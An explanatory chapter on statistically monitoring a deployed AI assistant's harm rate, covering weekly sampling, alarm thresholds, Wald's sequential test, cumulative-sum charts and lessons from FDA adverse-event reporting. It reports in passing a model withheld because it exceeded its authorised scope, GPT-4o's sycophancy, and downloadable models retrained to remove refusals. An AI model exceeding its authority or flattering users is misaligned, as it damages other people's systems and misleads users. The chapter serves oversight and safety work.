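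In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The loss ratio was probably much higher this time, because an agent that exceeds its authority can damage other people's systems, while customers who wait for a new version can usually keep using the old one. To judge whether OpenAI set the right threshold, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its authority, in what kinds of task, and what rate the company would have accepted.

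## Monitoring the harm rate after release

A harm rate measured before release can be out of date within weeks, because people find new uses for the assistant and the developer adds tools or edits the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the question for a released system is whether its behaviour has changed. The article is a discussion piece with no experiments, but engineers have used the methods it recommends in industrial quality control for decades.

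### Sampling live traffic

The developer can track the harm rate by drawing a random sample of responses every week and grading it by the rule used before release. Each response must have the same chance of selection, whatever its hour, language or topic. The grader must stay the same, because a stricter one would raise the measured rate even if the assistant had not changed. A developer who wants to replace the grader should run the old and new graders on the same responses for a few weeks.

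Williams and colleagues checked their deployment simulation of GPT-5.4 against about 700,000 conversations sampled from live traffic between 7 and 21 days after release. At the observed rate of 3.7 per 100,000, that sample would contain about 26 self-harm failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40%. The sample covers only two weeks, so it can't be used to detect changes in the rate months later.

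Most random samples of 10,000 messages contain none from people in acute crisis, as the earlier breakdown of the traffic showed. If the developer can identify these messages, it should sample them separately and report their harm rate on its own.

### What complaints and press reports can show

Complaints are easy to collect, but nobody knows what share of harmful responses leads to one. At a rate of 0.03%, the assistant gives about 21,000 harmful responses a week. If users report one in 200, the developer receives 105 complaints. If a newspaper story then prompts users to report one in 50, the number rises to 420 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

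The people who report harms are also unrepresentative of users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, collects the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant expected automated requests for feedback to draw answers only from unhappy users, and another said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These are opinions, but both give reasons not to treat the number of reports as a harm rate.

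Reports are much better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the GPT-4o update described earlier as its main example. Within days, users had posted many examples of its sycophancy on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that this failure was unusually easy to notice, because it affected all sorts of users and produced funny or shocking screenshots.

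They contrast it with Reddit posts about people who developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. When they wrote, these posts had led to magazine articles but no comparable public response from OpenAI. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for harms that develop slowly or affect few people.

### A weekly alarm

An alarm rule states in advance how many harmful responses in a sample will trigger an investigation. At the usual rate of 0.03%, a weekly sample of 10,000 contains 3 on average. Suppose the alarm goes off at 8 or more. The binomial distribution gives a 1.2% chance of this in any week when nothing has changed. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

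1 − (1 − 0.012)^52 ≈ 46%.

If the true rate doubles, the expected count rises to 6 and the chance of 8 or more rises to 26% a week. The developer then waits about four weeks (1/0.26) on average for an alarm. In that time the assistant gives about 80,000 more harmful responses than it would have at the old rate. The chance that four weeks pass without an alarm is 31%.

| Alarm at | False alarms, share of weeks | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average weeks to notice a doubling | Average weeks to notice a tripling |
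|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8.4% | 99% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 46% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 18% | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 6% | 12 | 2.4 |

A stricter alarm rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Reducing both false alarms and delay requires more data. With 50,000 responses a week and an alarm at 25 harmful ones, false alarms would occur in about 1.1% of weeks, and the developer would notice a doubling of the harm rate after 1.2 weeks on average.

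A 46% chance of a false alarm is tolerable if the alarm leads only to more grading. The developer could grade 50,000 fresh responses from the same week. It would expect 15 harmful ones at the old rate and 30 at double that rate. If it took 22 or more as confirming the increase, this second check would be wrong about 5% of the time in either case. The second check must leave out the original 10,000 responses, because an unusually high count among them set off the alarm.

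These calculations also assume that the developer knows the usual rate. If its only evidence is the original 3 in 10,000, the true weekly average could be 6, and the alarm would then go off in about a quarter of weeks even if the rate hadn't changed. The developer therefore needs to pool several weeks of grading before setting a sensible alarm. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for both a baseline and a stated deviation from it that triggers a review.

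### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Checking one rate many times raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many kinds of harm at once does. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of the valid steps in a model's reasoning. If its errors are independent, the monitor has a 22.6% chance of raising at least one false alarm in five valid steps.

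Adding each week's data to one growing sample doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating. Suppose the developer recalculates a p-value every week and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each test reuses the earlier data, so false alarms build up more slowly than with separate weekly samples, but the chance of at least one in 50 equally spaced checks is still about 32%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

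### Wald's sequential test

With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the developer can check after every response without this inflation. The test is used to choose between two harm rates fixed in advance, here 0.03% and 0.06%. The developer also sets α, the chance of wrongly settling on the higher rate, and β, the chance of wrongly settling on the lower one. Both are 5% here. The stopping limits below come from *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*.

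1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. Grade one response. If it is harmful, multiply the ratio by 0.0006/0.0003 = 2. If it is harmless, multiply by 0.9994/0.9997, or about 0.9997.
3. If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α = 19, stop and settle on the higher rate.
4. If it is at most β/(1 − α) = 1/19, stop and settle on the lower rate.
5. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With no harmful responses at all, the ratio falls to 1/19 after n responses, where

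n = ln 19 / −ln(0.9994/0.9997) ≈ 9,800.

Each harmful response doubles the ratio, so the test needs about 2,300 more harmless responses to end in favor of the lower rate. The original sample, with 3 harmful responses in 10,000, has a ratio of 0.40, so the test would continue. If no more harmful responses appeared, it would end in favor of the lower rate after about 16,700 responses in total. Five harmful responses among the first 1,700 would end it in favor of the higher rate.

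The developer can check the ratio constantly. If the true harm rate is the lower one, the ratio's average value stays at 1 however many responses the developer grades, so the chance that it reaches 19 at any point in the run is at most 1 in 19.

By Wald's approximations, the test needs an average of about 29,000 responses if the true rate is 0.03% and 23,000 if it is 0.06%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 52,000. Clinical trials also use the test to raise or ease concern about a safety outcome, according to software documentation on R-universe.

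The test saves fewer responses if the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. At a true rate of about 0.043%, it needs about 42,000 responses on average and is about equally likely to favor either rate. The test also assumes that the rate stays constant while the test runs. This assumption suits a single question in the first weeks after release, but the rate may still rise after the test has ended.

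### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart watches for a change that could come at any time. Xie traces this kind of detection to work by E. S. Page in 1954. The chart keeps a running total of how far the weekly counts exceed a reference value:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + X_t − 4),

where X_t is the number of harmful responses in week t and C starts at zero. The reference value lies between the 3 expected at the old rate and the 6 expected after a doubling. (The likelihood ratio gives 3/ln 2, or 4.33, rounded here to 4.) The alarm goes off when C reaches 7.

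Suppose six weekly samples contain 2, 3, 6, 5, 7 and 6 harmful responses. The total goes 0, 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8, so the alarm goes off in the sixth week. The simple rule would not have triggered an alarm during the four bad weeks, because no single week reached 8.

Without the floor at zero, a year of good weeks would take the total far below zero, and a real rise in the harm rate would have to make up that deficit before setting off an alarm.

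Starting from zero, this chart has about a 20% chance of a false alarm within a year and detects a doubling of the harm rate after 4.1 weeks on average. A rule that raises an alarm at a weekly count of 9 or more has a similar risk of false alarms but takes 6.5 weeks. The chart has no real advantage for a sudden tenfold rise, since either method would almost certainly detect it in the first week.

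### Variation within one release

All these rules treat the rate as constant until something goes wrong. A June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues compared how much ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates varied from week to week within a model release with how much they changed between releases. The median variation was larger within a release, but above the 75th percentile the variation was larger between releases, so the biggest changes came with new models. The comparison left out GPT-5.4 because the available data covered too little of its time in use.

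Part of this variation may come from OpenAI's own changes. The researchers warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments after release confound the comparison. A new system prompt can change a model's answers even when the model stays the same, so the result doesn't show that rates drift when the developer changes nothing.

Chance probably contributes as well. The study lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a misbehaviour that occurs 20 times in 100,000 responses would appear about three times a week. Counts that small vary widely from week to week even when the underlying rate is constant. Comparing whole releases averages out much of this noise.

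Real variation in the harm rate makes false alarms more common. Suppose the invented assistant's true rate alternates between 0.02% and 0.04% from week to week, so the average is still 0.03%. The alarm at 8 or more would then go off in 2.6% of weeks instead of 1.2%, and the chance of a false alarm within a year would rise from 46% to 75%.

One bad week after a release is poor evidence that the new model is worse. The developer should compare that week with the range of weekly rates under the old model and check what else changed. A better test is to keep a small random share of users on the old model for a while. If the harm rate rises in both groups, the new model is probably not the cause. Waiting for a second week of data is reasonable if the extra failures are insults, but reckless if they encourage suicide.

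### Handling a single severe report

Suppose a parent reports that the assistant recommended ten times the safe dose of a child's medicine. One report provides almost no information about the overall harm rate, but the developer can still investigate it quantitatively.

To reproduce a reported error, the developer replays the conversation with the same model version, system prompt and settings. If 20 of 1,000 fresh answers repeat the error, the probability that the conversation elicits it is about 2%, with an interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. This count should exclude the original failure because it is the reason for the test. Even 100 correct answers in a row wouldn't refute the report, because the probability could still be as high as 3%.

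The developer searches a week of traffic and finds 5,000 questions about the same kind of dose. If each had a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer, they would produce about 100 such answers. But the parent's wording may be riskier than most, because people report the prompts that went wrong. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 of the answers and find the error in 4. This implies about 40 dangerous answers a week, with an interval from 11 to 102.

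If the error began with an update ten weeks ago, about 400 people may have received such an answer. The search will have missed some cases, and the logs don't show who gave the medicine. Ordinary sampling would hardly ever have found this failure. With 40 cases in 70 million responses, a weekly sample of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

The developer's options include a narrow filter on dosage answers, a warning to the people affected, switching off the feature, or a return to the previous version. Here the harm is severe and a narrow filter imposes little burden, so the trade-off behind the action threshold favours acting at once, even though the filter would barely change the harm rate. The developer should then replay the same conversations to check that the fix works and that the model still answers harmless questions about medicine.

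Developers should plan these steps before they need them. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that it is often unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly.

### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports that lack a denominator. Lakhan (2026) explains in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* that the US FDA collects reports from health workers, consumers and manufacturers to identify potential safety signals. A signal is a reason to investigate, which requires other data.

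On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched a combined adverse event database for all the products it regulates, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The FDA warns users that it has not verified the reports, that a report doesn't prove the product caused the event, and that nobody can calculate rates of occurrence from the reports. The disclaimer quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* also rules out using the data alone to compare products or track changes in rates over time.

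Individual reports can reveal a harm, and comparing rates can then show who is most at risk. Dai and colleagues recount that doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in individual patients after Covid-19 vaccination. Later analysis of vaccine reports showed that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by age and sex from the start would have identified this group sooner. A chatbot developer could likewise split reports by language, topic or the user's age, although every extra split adds another chance of a false alarm.

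Unlike a drug regulator, a chatbot developer has logs of most conversations, so it can count similar cases and supply the denominator. But a chatbot may change several times in a month, while a drug's formula stays the same for years, so old chatbot reports may describe a system that no longer exists. Drug makers also have legal duties to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a system for AI developers and users to report incidents to government. Such a system would help outsiders learn of new failures, but its totals would have the same weakness as the FDA's.

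### What monitoring misses

A weekly sample of 10,000 is as likely to miss a very rare failure as a sample of that size before release.

Privacy rules also keep developers from sampling some conversations, such as the temporary chats and business accounts that OpenAI left out of its study. The excluded conversations may be riskier, since people may choose a temporary chat for the things they most want to hide. If 30% of the invented assistant's traffic couldn't be sampled and had a harm rate of 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.051%, but the developer would still report 0.03%. The developer should at least state what share of traffic its sample covers and watch whether that share changes.

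When other companies build products on a model, its developer often can't see what those products do with the answers. Rao and colleagues cite privacy promises to business customers as one obstacle to sharing this information. Models that people download and run on their own computers are even harder to monitor, because the developer has no traffic to sample. The developer also can't withdraw a faulty version, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people can adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for this. For downloadable models, outside reports and tests of the released version are almost the only evidence, and neither gives a harm rate in use.
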